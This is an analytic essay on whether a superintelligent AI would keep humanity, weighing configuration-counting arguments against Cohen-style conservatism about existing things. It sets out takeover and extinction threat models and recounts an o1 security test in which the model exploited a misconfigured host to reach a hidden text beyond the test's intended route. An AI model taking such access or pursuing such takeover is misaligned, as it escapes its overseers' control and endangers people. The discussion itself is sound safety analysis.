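# Would an AI keep the human world? The argument that preservation is an unlikely choice among all possible arrangements

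## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems whose goals match the ones their makers intend. One argument in the field holds that if an AI far more capable than humanity came to control the Earth, it would probably not keep the human world, meaning living people and their cities, institutions, records and cultures. Its supporters reason that matter can be arranged in a vast number of ways, almost none of which contain people, so an AI that picked the arrangement it liked best would be unlikely to pick one that does. This reasoning doesn't depend on the AI being hostile.

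Suppose a person receives a computer drive that holds a stranger's files. The new owner can keep the files, overwrite them, or leave them alone and use only the free space. The drive could hold a vast number of other sets of files, so an owner with no interest in the stranger would be very lucky to find the ideal contents already there. On this argument, a superintelligence would be in the same position with the Earth.

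The opposing view is that the existing contents have advantages over the countless other options. The owner may value the files because they are the stranger's, or may find them useful, and wiping them takes some effort. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about a future where humanity survives without much power, says that under a superintelligence some things might persist "by virtue of already existing", even though they are not the best things it could create.

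### Configurations, optimisers and goals

A configuration is one complete arrangement of the matter and energy in a region, such as the Earth. The timber and bricks on a building site have an enormous number of possible configurations, and only a few of them form a house that matches the blueprint. *The ground of optimization*, an essay on what it means for a physical system to pursue a target, describes builders in a sealed chamber with materials and a blueprint. If somebody sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders replace it the next day, and the system still ends up in one of the few configurations with a finished house.

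A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For instance, a collector of mountain photographs might score a storage drive by how many of them it holds.

An optimiser is an agent that searches among the available outcomes for one that scores high on its utility function. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper on how training can produce systems with objectives of their own, illustrates the idea with a bottle cap. The cap holds water in a bottle very well, but it doesn't search for anything. The optimiser is the person who searched through possible tools until one worked.

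In its simplest form, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write it, the optimiser's choice is

$$\arg\max_{a \in \text{Actions}} f(a),$$

which means the action *a* whose score *f(a)* is highest. Say the collector would end up with 40 mountain photographs by keeping the drive as it is, 5,000 by filling the free space, and 9,000 by overwriting everything. The collector overwrites everything, without having any opinion about the stranger. Now add a second term to the utility function, worth 10,000 points if the stranger's files survive intact. The scores become 10,040, 15,000 and 9,000, and the same search now ends with the collector using the free space. The drive and the options are the same in both cases, and so is the collector's skill at searching.

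An optimiser looks for the highest score, so it isn't enough for what already exists to score fairly well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, make this point in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. They often meet the mistaken argument that an AI will have aesthetic preferences and humans make art, so the AI will keep humans to make art. The argument lacks a reason to think that humans would be the best source of whatever the AI finds beautiful.

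A superintelligence is an AI far better than any human or group of humans, including companies and governments, at planning for and achieving almost any goal. A chess program that beats every grandmaster isn't a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers intended. For example, a hospital system meant to cure patients is misaligned if it instead pursues a high count of patients marked as cured. This can happen because engineers do not set a modern AI's parameters by hand. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* explains that they specify an objective and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm searches for parameters that do well on the objective. Sometimes the result may itself be an optimiser with its own objective, which may differ from the one the engineers specified. An AI could have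 goals nobody intended and still want humans around, so misalignment does not imply hostility or even indifference to people.

### Why intelligence does not settle the matter

Most participants on both sides accept some form of the orthogonality thesis, so they don't assume that any sufficiently intelligent AI would come to see people as worth keeping. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) formulated the thesis as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His examples are an AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, one that calculates digits of pi forever, and one that maximises the number of paperclips.

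*The ground of optimization* describes a robot whose goal is to move a vase to a certain spot. Changing a few of the robot's memory registers gives it the goal of moving the vase somewhere else, while its information about vases and floors stays the same. This example makes the thesis less strange because it shows that the same skill can serve different goals. However, nobody has shown that a superintelligence's goals would be so easy to change.

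Bostrom attaches some caveats to the thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. One might also object that some goals are irrational, so a truly intelligent agent would drop them. Bostrom responds with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays, and so would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom doesn't decide whether this is irrational, because he only needs it to be possible for the man to be an excellent planner. Similarly, he argues that even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly without being able to understand them. This narrows the thesis to intelligence in the sense of skill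 at planning, but that is the sense that matters for what happens to the Earth, since an AI could dismantle a city without being rational in Parfit's sense.

Sceptics about AI risk often concede the core of this. Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps of the case for danger he denied, listing the orthogonality thesis first. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but was unsure about the rest because he found Yudkowsky's wording too full of jargon.

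Conceding the orthogonality thesis gives away less than it may seem to. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals an actual superintelligence is likely to have. A superintelligence devoted to human welfare is just as possible as one devoted to pi. Bostrom does make a further claim about likelihood, that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build than a human-like set of values. But he wrote that in 2012, before engineers began to train AI systems on enormous quantities of human writing. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that such training might leave an AI with at least a slight regard for humanity, comparable to the reluctance most people would feel to let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took few resources. Both claims are conjectures, and someone who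 fully accepts the orthogonality thesis can agree with either.

### What "keeping" can mean

People who argue over whether an AI would keep humanity often have different outcomes in mind. At least five are worth separating.

An AI might keep a record of humanity and nothing else. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story of this kind in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also on If Anyone Builds It, and call it the most plausible one they know in which humans go on living after such an AI. The AI keeps records of the humans who once lived and sends out probes to harvest the stars. Far away, the probes meet aliens who have their own superintelligence, and the aliens buy a copy of the record. A good enough record might also allow humanity to be restarted. In the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one commenter describes how a stingy superintelligence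 could reboot humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs posing as humans in the first generation to pass on the culture. The commenter acknowledges that this would kill everybody now alive.

People might also continue as software. The aliens in Yudkowsky and Soares's story run their copies of humans in a kind of digital zoo. The same online discussion includes a plan that sounds less resource-intensive, which is to scan everyone, then run the scans or rebuild the bodies when it suits the AI. Whether this keeps a person or only makes a new one is a separate question. In discussing whether future technology could restore a frozen brain, one participant says that a being with his memories but without his first-person view would be more like a twin brother who split off late in life. Anyone who agrees with him would see running people as software as closer to keeping a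 record of them than to keeping them alive.

Or living people might survive in a confined place, as animals do in a reserve. The usual comparison is with conservation. Humans work to save species that are of no use to them, so perhaps AIs would do the same for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy* that the wish to preserve nature looks like a quirk of human psychology, and that they expect an AI to have strange desires of its own instead. Even if the comparison holds, AIs would decide how large the reserve is and which people live in it, as conservationists do for animals.

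Another possibility is that the Earth stays habitable, with its air, oceans and sunlight. This is separate from whether humans survive, because an AI could house humans elsewhere and take the Earth apart for materials, or leave the Earth habitable with nobody on it. Whether the Earth would keep its sunlight is disputed. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that the Earth would lose its share. He notes that his argument assumes at least one superintelligence would go far enough to take all the sunlight, rather than every one of them stopping after a few gigawatts.

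The most demanding outcome is a humanity that still directs its own affairs. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is mainly about futures that fall short of this, in which people survive and may live extremely well, but superintelligences hold nearly all the resources and no human can ever grow to their level. A reply under the essay puts extinction at about 20% and gives humanity perhaps a 2% chance of obtaining a significant part of the reachable universe. Most of the remaining probability goes to futures where people live comfortably without power. These are one person's guesses, given without a calculation. The essay also suggests that self-direction has degrees, since people could make their own decisions within their share of the resources without having had any say in its size.

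An argument for one of these outcomes may not support another. If an AI would find human history worth studying, that is a reason to expect it to keep an archive, but not to keep anyone alive. If an AI would want all of the Sun's output, that threatens life on the Earth's surface but not the archive. The outcomes also differ greatly in how much of its resources an AI would have to use. Two people can predict the same future, with a complete digital library and no living humans, and disagree about whether the AI kept the human world or destroyed it.

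### Where the drive image fits, and where it misleads

The image is accurate in two ways. Matter is limited, as storage is. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* lists the long-run constraints on a superintelligence as the available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe. Matter is also rewritable, given good enough technology. Bostrom expects that mature technology could turn space, matter and energy to almost any purpose. No one has such technology now, so this assumes a superintelligence could develop it. A superintelligence would also have the option of using only the free space, which is large, since the essay puts about four billion galaxies within reach.

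The image misleads because the owner of a drive is outside it, while a real AI would be part of the world it changes. Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching a screen. He can hold the entire game in his head, and nothing in the game can change him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an accurate model of it, and she is made of the same kind of pieces as everything around her, so whatever changes the world may change her too.

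Much of the formal theory of ideal agents describes agents like Alexei. Its best-known model is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that learns and plans as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the original AIXI treats itself as acting on its environment from outside, with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. The paper presents both positive and negative results for joint AIXI, a variant that models its own actions as well as its observations. There is still no settled theory of agents like Emmy.

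The computer game Core War is closer to the real situation than the drive is. In it, programs compete for the same memory they occupy, so a program that overwrites all of the memory also overwrites itself. *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, a proposal for testing agents like Emmy, takes inspiration from the game.

Applying this to the Earth changes a few things. An AI's computers and power stations would be part of the contents, so it could not begin by wiping everything, and it would have to reach any new configuration by steps from the present one. It could not compare every possible configuration. The contents would also have helped to make the AI, because its makers trained it on human writing. These differences are not enough to defeat the argument, since humans also live inside the world they rebuild and have still cleared a great many forests. But they do mean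 that the AI would be making a series of choices from inside the world, rather than a single choice from outside among all possible Earths.

The two views differ on three questions. Does the fact that almost no possible arrangement of the Earth contains people make it unlikely that an AI would choose one that does? Would an AI's goals refer to the particular world it finds, or only to features that a good replacement could also have? How much would an AI have to care about people to keep them, given what it would have to give up to do so?

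## The case that keeping the human world would be an unlikely choice

The argument that a superintelligence would be unlikely to keep the human world has four premises. Keeping the human world here means that living people and the things they have made continue to exist on Earth, so preserving only an archive of them would not count.

1. A superintelligence could rearrange the Earth into almost any configuration that physics allows.
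2. It would rank those configurations by its own goals and bring about the one it ranked highest.
3. Configurations that contain the human world are a tiny share of the total.
4. Nothing in the AI's goals favours the configurations in that tiny share.
5. So the highest-ranked configuration almost certainly does not contain the human world.

AISafety.info, a team of specialists and volunteers who answer questions about AI risk, argues in *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* that a superintelligence would keep pushing the world towards the state it most prefers and overcome whatever is in the way. Most possible configurations of atoms contain no humans, and if the state it prefers is one of these, human life eventually dies out.

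### A drive small enough to count

Suppose the stranger's drive holds only 20 bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. It then has 2 to the power of 20 possible configurations, or 1,048,576, and the stranger's files are one of them. Suppose also that the new owner's scores behave like independent random draws, as if somebody had attached a random number to every configuration, with no ties. Every configuration then has the same chance of getting the top score, so the chance that the stranger's files get it is

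$$\frac{1}{2^{20}} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

or about one in a million. With 100 bits the chance falls to about 8 in 10<sup>31</sup>, and 100 bits is only enough to store about twelve letters of plain text.

On average, about 524,000 of the other configurations would rank above the stranger's files. Even if the files ranked above 99.9% of the alternatives, the owner would still have about a thousand better ones to choose from.

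Under the same assumptions, a bigger drive doesn't make the files more likely to survive, even though the owner could leave them alone and use the free space. Suppose the files take up 20 bits of an enormous drive. For every configuration that keeps those 20 bits unchanged, 1,048,575 others differ from it only in those bits. The chance that the best configuration preserves the files is therefore still about one in a million. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the Solar System in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have slightly less energy if it left a gap for the Earth's sunlight. The size of the Solar System gives it no reason to accept that loss, unless it has some fondness for something that lives on the Earth.

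Unlike a file that one wrong bit would ruin, the human world would survive if somebody moved a grain of sand, so a vast number of configurations would count as keeping it. If a thousand of the configurations of the 20-bit drive counted as keeping the files, the chance would rise to about 1 in 1,000. The chance of keeping the human world therefore depends on the share of configurations that contain it, which supporters think is minute because people can only live in a narrow range of conditions. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* describes several things an AI might do with the Earth for practical reasons. Everyone would die if it covered the surface with data centres and factories whose waste heat scorched the planet, or if it did the opposite and cooled the planet almost to absolute zero because computers can run more efficiently in the cold.

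The calculation assumes that the owner can reach and compare every configuration, that rewriting the drive uses no resources, and that the owner won't settle for less than the top score. It also assumes that a configuration gets no bonus for being the one already there, and that two configurations get unrelated scores even if they differ by a single bit. The last assumption is false for the collector of mountain photographs, who would score two almost identical drives almost the same. The calculation doesn't show whether the assumptions hold for a real AI.

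### Would an AI have the power, and use all of it?

One objection to the first premise is that humans are very hard to wipe out. A participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity, reported that this was perhaps the most common argument there against the idea that AI would cause extinction. Even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and some people live in places so remote that an AI might have no reason to go after them.

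*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* replies that the AI wouldn't have to hunt survivors down. A nuclear explosion has a limited blast radius, and immunity eventually limits a pandemic, but an AI in control of the world could keep expanding its industry until it ran short of matter and energy in the Solar System. The side effects would kill people even in remote places. This is convincing if the AI has uncontested control and keeps expanding. AISafety.info acknowledges that people could survive if nobody builds a superintelligence, if its makers align or control it, or if somebody stops it partway through a takeover. They might also survive if the AI cares about them a little.

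It is less obvious that an AI would insist on the highest-ranked configuration. Plenty of people stop when they have enough, and an AI might too. Yudkowsky expects at least some AIs to keep going. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he cites, among other examples, Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Stockfish defends every pawn, though it has no feelings about them, because it searches for moves that lead to a win and losing pawns makes a win less likely. Programmers could make a version that gives away a pawn when it is sure to win, but that version wouldn't be any simpler to build.

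Another example comes from a security test of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text, but a bug had kept the software from starting. o1 scanned the network and found that a configuration mistake gave it access to the system running the test. It then started a new copy of the software with a command that printed the hidden text. Yudkowsky argues that training an AI on harder and harder problems tends to produce this kind of persistence, and that companies would replace a less persistent AI with a more profitable one.

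Readers of the essay replied with examples of programs that do ease off. One described AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which often gives away points near the end of a game it is certain to win and finishes ahead by the smallest possible margin. Another pointed to a program that plays the board game Hex but doesn't take the quickest route to victory. Its developers tried penalising long routes, but this either had no effect or made it play worse.

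The most likely explanation is that these programs had goals they could fully achieve. AlphaGo's goal was to win, and a win by half a point is as good as a win by fifty. An AI whose goal was to cure one disease might also stop once it succeeded. Yudkowsky thinks training might instead give an AI a hundred goals, and that the AI could probably serve at least one of them a little better by using a little more energy. That one goal would be enough to give it a reason to use all of the Sun's output, even if the other ninety-nine were easy to satisfy. He also suggests that a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it, because that could take the least effort. This is a reasonable case for expecting at least some AIs to use all the energy they can get, but it depends on predictions about systems that nobody has built.

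### Why would its goals not favour people?

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because an AI that wanted the human world to continue would rank configurations with people in them above the rest. Yudkowsky defended a similar premise early on, in a 2009 essay on the fragility of human values. He argued that human value has many parts, and that a future missing just one of them could lose almost everything worthwhile.

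One of Yudkowsky's examples was boredom. People don't want to do the same thing over and over, even if it is the best thing they know. He argued that most possible optimisers would explore for as long as exploring was efficient, then spend most of their time repeating the best option they had found. An AI that shared every human value except boredom might fill the future with copies of one wonderful experience.

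In the discussion that followed, he compared hoping for a good future from an AI without human values to hoping that a random lottery ticket will win. He summed up the problem as "big space, small target, poor aim". People kept offering him new reasons why things would turn out well, as a gambler can keep thinking of reasons why a ticket will win, but none of these reasons improved the aim.

Yudkowsky was counting the sets of values an AI could have, while the drive calculation counts the ways to arrange the Earth. He was also asking whether the future would be worth anything by human standards, and a future could in principle be very good by those standards even if nobody alive today were in it. His argument is still relevant to whether an AI would keep the human world, because values picked from a huge range of possibilities without much aim would be unlikely to include a wish to keep people.

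The economist Robin Hanson, who disagreed with the essay, asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human values, since evolution had no goal of producing them. Yudkowsky replied that people judge evolution's result to be fortunate by using the values it gave them. Whatever values evolution had produced, the creatures with them would probably have approved of them, so there was no target to miss. The makers of an AI do have a target, because human values already exist and people want the AI to share them. This answers Hanson's question well, but it doesn't show how bad the makers' aim would be.

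Another reader compared human values to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its rule for evaluating positions had 8,000 parts, but a programmer who lost them all could build a working replacement just by knowing that the aim was to win at chess. The reader suggested that an AI might similarly recover human values from some simple purpose they serve. Somebody objected that if Deep Blue had loved each of the 8,000 parts for its own sake, replacing them would have destroyed what it loved, even if the replacement won just as many games. People value friendship and music in this way, and would not be content with an AI that had found a more efficient way to achieve whatever evolution was selecting for.

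Yudkowsky thought some sets of values were more likely than others. He thought an evolved alien species would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, had a medium chance of having something like human boredom, and was unlikely to have a sense of humour. For an AI that maximises paperclips, he rated the chance of pleasure and pain as medium and the chances of boredom and humour as low. These were rough labels, and one reader complained that he hadn't explained why he chose them. He was also imagining an AI that grew out of self-improving code or that careless people had programmed. Companies now train AI systems on huge amounts of human writing, which might bring the systems' values closer to human ones. But supporters of the argument think that even if an AI picked up some generosity or moral principles from that writing, it might still not keep the human world.

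### Would a generous AI choose humans?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence for the Earth's sunlight to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. That is about the same fraction of his $170 billion as the Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would refuse unless he had his own reason to agree.

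Yudkowsky adds that it wouldn't help much if Arnault gave money away at random. He could give away $77 a little over 2 billion times before running out, but there are far more possible things to spend $77 on. If there were 10<sup>20</sup> of them, for example, the chance that any particular one would get the money would be about 1 in 45 billion. This is the same calculation as for the drive, except that Arnault gets billions of choices instead of one.

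Several readers objected that real billionaires do give to charity. One estimated that Arnault had given away about $100 million, and another thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. An AI would also have to preserve only one Earth, not billions, since humans need only one.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that this objection privileges one very specific beneficiary. To privilege a hypothesis is to single it out for serious attention without evidence that favors it over the alternatives. A detective with no clues would do this by asking whether a particular baker committed a murder in a large city. Someone might have good reason to think an AI would be generous but no reason to think it would be generous to humans. Gwern pointed out that Arnault's donations went to causes like rebuilding Notre-Dame and feeding the poor in France, which would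 not help a stranger who wrote to him asking for $77.

To show who the other candidates might be, Gwern imagined people begging a future AI called GPT-100 to spare the Earth. GPT-100 answers that they are only one of its many predecessors. If it gave humans an Earth, GPT-99 would want one too, and so would every other predecessor. An older generation of AIs is struggling nearby and seems more deserving. If GPT-100 honoured anyone for contributing to its existence, it would choose the early hominids who invented fire and language, but they are long gone. It also asks what humans did to preserve the Neanderthals. For its historical research, it would rather simulate humanity than keep the original, because simulations need fewer resources and could start in 1999, before AI had influenced the culture.

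One reader replied that humans are special because they created written culture, industrial technology and AI. This is a fair point against the idea that humans are just one of billions of possible beneficiaries, since an AI interested in its own origins would have a reason to notice them. But noticing humans is different from being willing to use resources to keep them alive, and GPT-100 in the story knows who built its ancestors. The charge of privileging one beneficiary is strongest against people who simply assume that a generous AI would be generous to us, and weaker against those who can explain why it would favor humans in particular.

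### Would an AI with humane morals choose humans?

An essay that appeared online in spring 2026 responds to people who think that a slightly misaligned superintelligence would still value human lives too much to sacrifice them. The author worries that an AI that had learned something like human morality would take the reasons people give for ranking themselves above animals and use them to rank other beings above people.

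Many people think that a human life matters more than a squirrel's because humans are more intelligent or have richer experiences. There could be minds that exceed humans in these respects by as much as humans exceed squirrels. They might also be more varied than people, make better art, feel more happiness and never suffer from mental illness. If an AI accepted these reasons for putting people first, and could use the Earth's resources to support either ten billion humans or ten billion of these other minds, it would choose the other minds.

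The author thinks it would be hard to find a stable principle that puts humans above animals without naming either, and that leaves no room for anything above humans. One possibility is a threshold above which every being counts equally. This would stop superior minds from outranking people, but an AI that followed it might use all its resources to make as many beings as possible just above the threshold. It's also unclear how the principle would apply to minds that can merge and split, such as whether a thousand people merged into one mind would count as one being or a thousand. Letting extra ability count for less and less above the threshold leads to similar problems.

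Tests might not reveal the danger. The AI in the essay gives sensible answers when asked whether it is worse to kick a puppy or kill a mosquito, or how much money a hospital should get. It does something terrible only in a situation nobody could test, when it has the power to create better minds and humans are using the resources it would need.

An obvious reply is that most people think killing someone is much worse than failing to create someone. An AI with this view could wish for better minds and still refuse to kill anybody to make room for them. The essay responds that people can destroy animals without setting out to exterminate them. When engineers plan a hydroelectric dam, nobody adds up the harm to the squirrels in the valley. But people don't generally think killing a squirrel is murder, whereas an AI with human morals presumably would think killing a person is. The dam is a better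 model for an AI that gives human lives some value, but not much.

Academic philosophy gives some support to the idea of beings that outrank humans. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether entities could someday deserve priority over humans, just as a human life deserves priority over a frog's. He sees three possible ways this could happen. In the most straightforward, an entity has much more of something people already consider morally important. For a classical utilitarian, who thinks pleasure and pain are what matter, that entity could be a machine capable of vastly more happiness than any person.

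Some people already reason somewhat like the AI in the essay. Matthew Barnett's *A reflection on the posts I have written* challenges a view common among longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, that AI policy should mainly aim to preserve or empower the human species. Barnett suspects that this view comes from a bias towards humans, and thinks future AIs might create as much moral value as humans or more. He expects his position to remain unpopular for a long time. He is writing about policy priorities, so it doesn't follow that he would let an AI kill people who are alive now. But his writing shows that someone can start from human moral ideas and end up with no special preference for humanity, so an AI that learned from human writing might do the same.

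The spring 2026 essay argues only that human ideas could plausibly develop this way in a mind that takes them further than people do, not that such an AI would have discovered a deeper moral truth. The essay recommends building AI systems with a specific commitment to humanity's continuation, much as a nation defends its own people without first asking whether some other nation deserves the land more. The premise that nothing in the AI's goals favours people would then be false. But building in such a commitment might be difficult. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that it would be hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions even if it were willing to follow them.

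### Looking at the human world from outside

A comment under the same essay gives one of the clearest statements of the whole argument, without numbers. The commenter says it would be "deeply unnatural" for a very smart AI to look at the human world from outside, knowing that it could put anything else there, and decide that this was the best possible use of the atoms and energy. The imagined AI also makes sure that humans have plenty of resources to flourish in the future. The commenter calls such values extremely sharp, which seems to mean that they must pick out one narrow target from an enormous range.

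The commenter doesn't think this has much to do with AIs being alien. Suppose humanity developed well for another million years, then found a second Earth whose people were about as advanced as we are today. The commenter thinks even that humanity would probably not consider the second Earth the best thing that could be there. If so, it would be strange to expect more from an AI. The commenter's only evidence is that human civilisations have not usually been kind to less developed ones. History has plenty of examples, but the conquerors were often competing for land and labour, and none of them had developed well for a million years. People in the distant future could easily be horrified at the thought of clearing an inhabited planet.

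An AI also would not need to judge people the best use of their atoms, as the comment supposes, because it could leave them alone for other reasons. Most people would refuse to demolish a neighbour's house even if they did not think it was the best possible building for the plot. The comment is most persuasive about an AI that gives no weight to what is already on Earth and considers only what would be best to build there.

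The commenter contrasts this with a human world that judges itself. People naturally think that they are doing interesting things and should avoid killing themselves. They already care about their families and unfinished projects, so they can decide to carry on without comparing themselves with every other possible use of their atoms. Similarly, the person who wrote the files on the drive would want to keep them for reasons that a new owner might not share.

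The commenter therefore recommends making sure that nothing is ever in a position to judge the human world from outside, instead of trying to build an AI that would make an unnatural judgement in our favour. The commenter thinks this requires a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a human can.

The comment also describes how people could flourish without anybody in charge deciding that they deserve to. Societies could arrange local incentives to reward humane behaviour, and people might then do well even in a chaotic world that nobody steers. This would work only if people and their institutions stayed useful, and they might not if machines could replace them at everything. So the commenter thinks this approach would also require a ban.

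Showing that a preference for keeping humans would be unnatural is not enough to justify a ban. Dog breeders have produced temperaments that would be very unlikely in the wild, and engineers might be able to produce an AI with an unlikely fondness for people. The commenter lists trying to build such an AI as one possible approach and doesn't argue that it must fail. Someone could therefore accept the rest of the comment, agree with the essay above it, and try to build an AI with a specific commitment to humanity instead of supporting a ban.

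## The case that existing things count for their own sake

Most people would spare a neighbour's house because it already exists and somebody lives in it. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov argues that a superintelligence could let parts of the human world persist for a similar reason.

Nesov points out that an AI could optimise the world without imposing its own plan on everyone in it, because not coercing others is also a possible aim, and a superintelligence could pursue it as thoroughly as any other. An AI that maximises paperclips can work out its ideal Earth without knowing who lives there, but one that aims to avoid coercion first has to find out who is there and what they are trying to do. It would have to leave a planet of farmers their fields, but could build whatever it liked on a lifeless planet. The results differ because the aim's content depends on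 the initial conditions, meaning the world as it was before the AI began to optimise.

Nesov compares a superintelligence governing a whole region to the laws of physics. People obey those laws in every detail without having their will coerced, and they could likewise make their own decisions in such a region. This is a good reply to the claim that thorough optimisation rules out autonomy. It is less reassuring about what an AI would do, because an AI could have goals that people get in the way of, while physics has none.

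In his example of the intelligent octopuses that people would be reluctant to let die out, it matters that their civilisation already exists. Hardly anyone is troubled that there are no octopus cities today. But if divers found one tomorrow, many people would be horrified by a plan to drain the sea around it, even if they had never thought that octopuses were the best possible use of the seabed.

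### Particular value and personal value

The left-wing philosopher G. A. Cohen gave this attitude its best-known defence. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) describes a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen rejects the idea that things matter only for the amount of value they contain, which would imply that swapping a good thing for a slightly better one is always an improvement.

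Cohen gives two main reasons for the bias. The first is particular value, the value a thing has as the individual thing it is, which an equally good replacement would not inherit. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate it with Michelangelo's statue of David. Suppose Michelangelo could destroy David and use its rare material to carve an Eve that everyone agreed would be even more beautiful. On Cohen's view, he should leave David alone, because agreeing to the swap would mean caring about the statue's beauty but not about the statue itself.

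The second reason is personal value, which a thing has because of its special relation to someone. A bride may keep her wedding dress even if she could exchange it for a finer one, because she wasn't married in the finer one. Pugh and colleagues also describe a family with an old, arthritic dog called Jessie. A friend offers them a puppy, which would be cuter and better at playing with the children. If they put Jessie down to make room for the puppy, they might end up with a better pet, but they would have failed to value Jessie.

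*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) uses a similar case, from the Book of Job, to explain what a replacement leaves out. God allows Satan to destroy Job's family and wealth, then gives Job ten more children and twice as many animals as before. The new children may be just as lovable, but Job still has reason to wish that the first ones had lived.

Cohen allowed that a large enough gain can outweigh the bias. If Jessie were blind, deaf and in pain, the family might be right to put her down, though they should still regret losing her. He also thought that justice always comes first. But he didn't say how strong the bias is in general. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes a draft in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how far people should honour this truth when it conflicts with others.

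Cohen applied both reasons to humanity. Humans have a certain form of value, which is a reason to preserve them as they are, and humans themselves have a further reason, which is that "they are us". Pugh and colleagues point out that the first reason doesn't require human nature to be better than other possible natures. If evolution had produced very different creatures, their nature would have been the one worth preserving. Someone who holds this view can therefore accept that humans are very unlikely to be the best of all possible beings and still think there is reason to preserve them.

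The view also offers a reply to the worry that an AI with humane morals would replace people with minds that are more intelligent or have richer experiences. *It’s OK to be biased towards humans*, an online essay about AI art and superintelligence, warns against basing people's worth on an abstract trait such as cognition, because someone can then point to a machine with more of it. If people have particular value, having more of the trait doesn't automatically entitle a machine to replace them.

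This reasoning applies most clearly to people alive now. Pugh and colleagues note that what exists is individual humans, not an abstract humanity, and that future humans don't exist yet. But the reasoning can also cover much of the rest of the human world. Nebel's examples of things worth preserving include the *Mona Lisa*, cultures and the University of Oxford.

Preserving something in Cohen's sense allows it to change. He wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its essential character, but not necessarily every detail. Pugh and colleagues suggest that installing electricity there was compatible with this, but that turning the chapel into a gym might not be. An AI with the same attitude could cure diseases and rebuild the sewers without treating existing people as replaceable.

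### Scoring the history as well as the result

The difference between these values and the ones in the drive calculation can be written down exactly. Let a history *h* be the whole sequence of configurations from the start, *c*<sub>0</sub>, to the end, *c*<sub>T</sub>. An outcome-only goal looks at the last configuration and nothing else:

$$U_{\text{outcome}}(h) = f(c_T).$$

A history-based goal can also take account of what was there before and what happened to it. One simple version is

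$$U_{\text{history}}(h) = f(c_T) - k\,D(h),$$

where *D(h)* is 1 if the agent destroyed what it found at the start and 0 if it didn't, and *k* is the penalty for doing so.

Suppose an AI can keep an old town, or kill its inhabitants and build a new town for different people who would be slightly happier. The old town scores 100 as a final configuration and the new one scores 101. Replacing the existing town carries a penalty of 20. The table also shows the reverse case, in which the new town already exists.

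| Town there at the start | What the AI does | Outcome-only score | History-based score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Old | Keeps it | 100 | 100 |
| Old | Replaces it with the new town | 101 | 81 |
| New | Keeps it | 101 | 101 |
| New | Replaces it with the old town | 100 | 80 |

An AI with the outcome-only goal ends up with the new town whichever town it starts with, while one with the history-based goal keeps the town it finds.

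This may look like a contradiction, since the second AI prefers the old town in one case and the new town in the other. Nebel discusses a solution from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who attach each preference to a starting point. If *x* is the old town and *y* is the new one, the AI's preferences are

$$x \succ_x y \quad\text{and}\quad y \succ_y x,$$

which means that it prefers *x* to *y* when *x* is already there, and *y* to *x* when *y* is. It never holds both preferences at once. In terms of histories, its ranking doesn't change at all, because keeping the old town and rebuilding the old town on the ruins of the new one are different histories, even though they end in the same place.

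The contrast is clearest if the replacement is a perfect copy. If the AI destroys the old town and rebuilds it atom for atom, including inhabitants who seem to remember growing up there, the final configuration is the same as if the AI had done nothing. Every outcome-only goal therefore gives the two histories the same score, but the history-based goal scores the copy 20 points lower. Photographs and memories can't distinguish the two histories, because the copied town has the same ones as the original.

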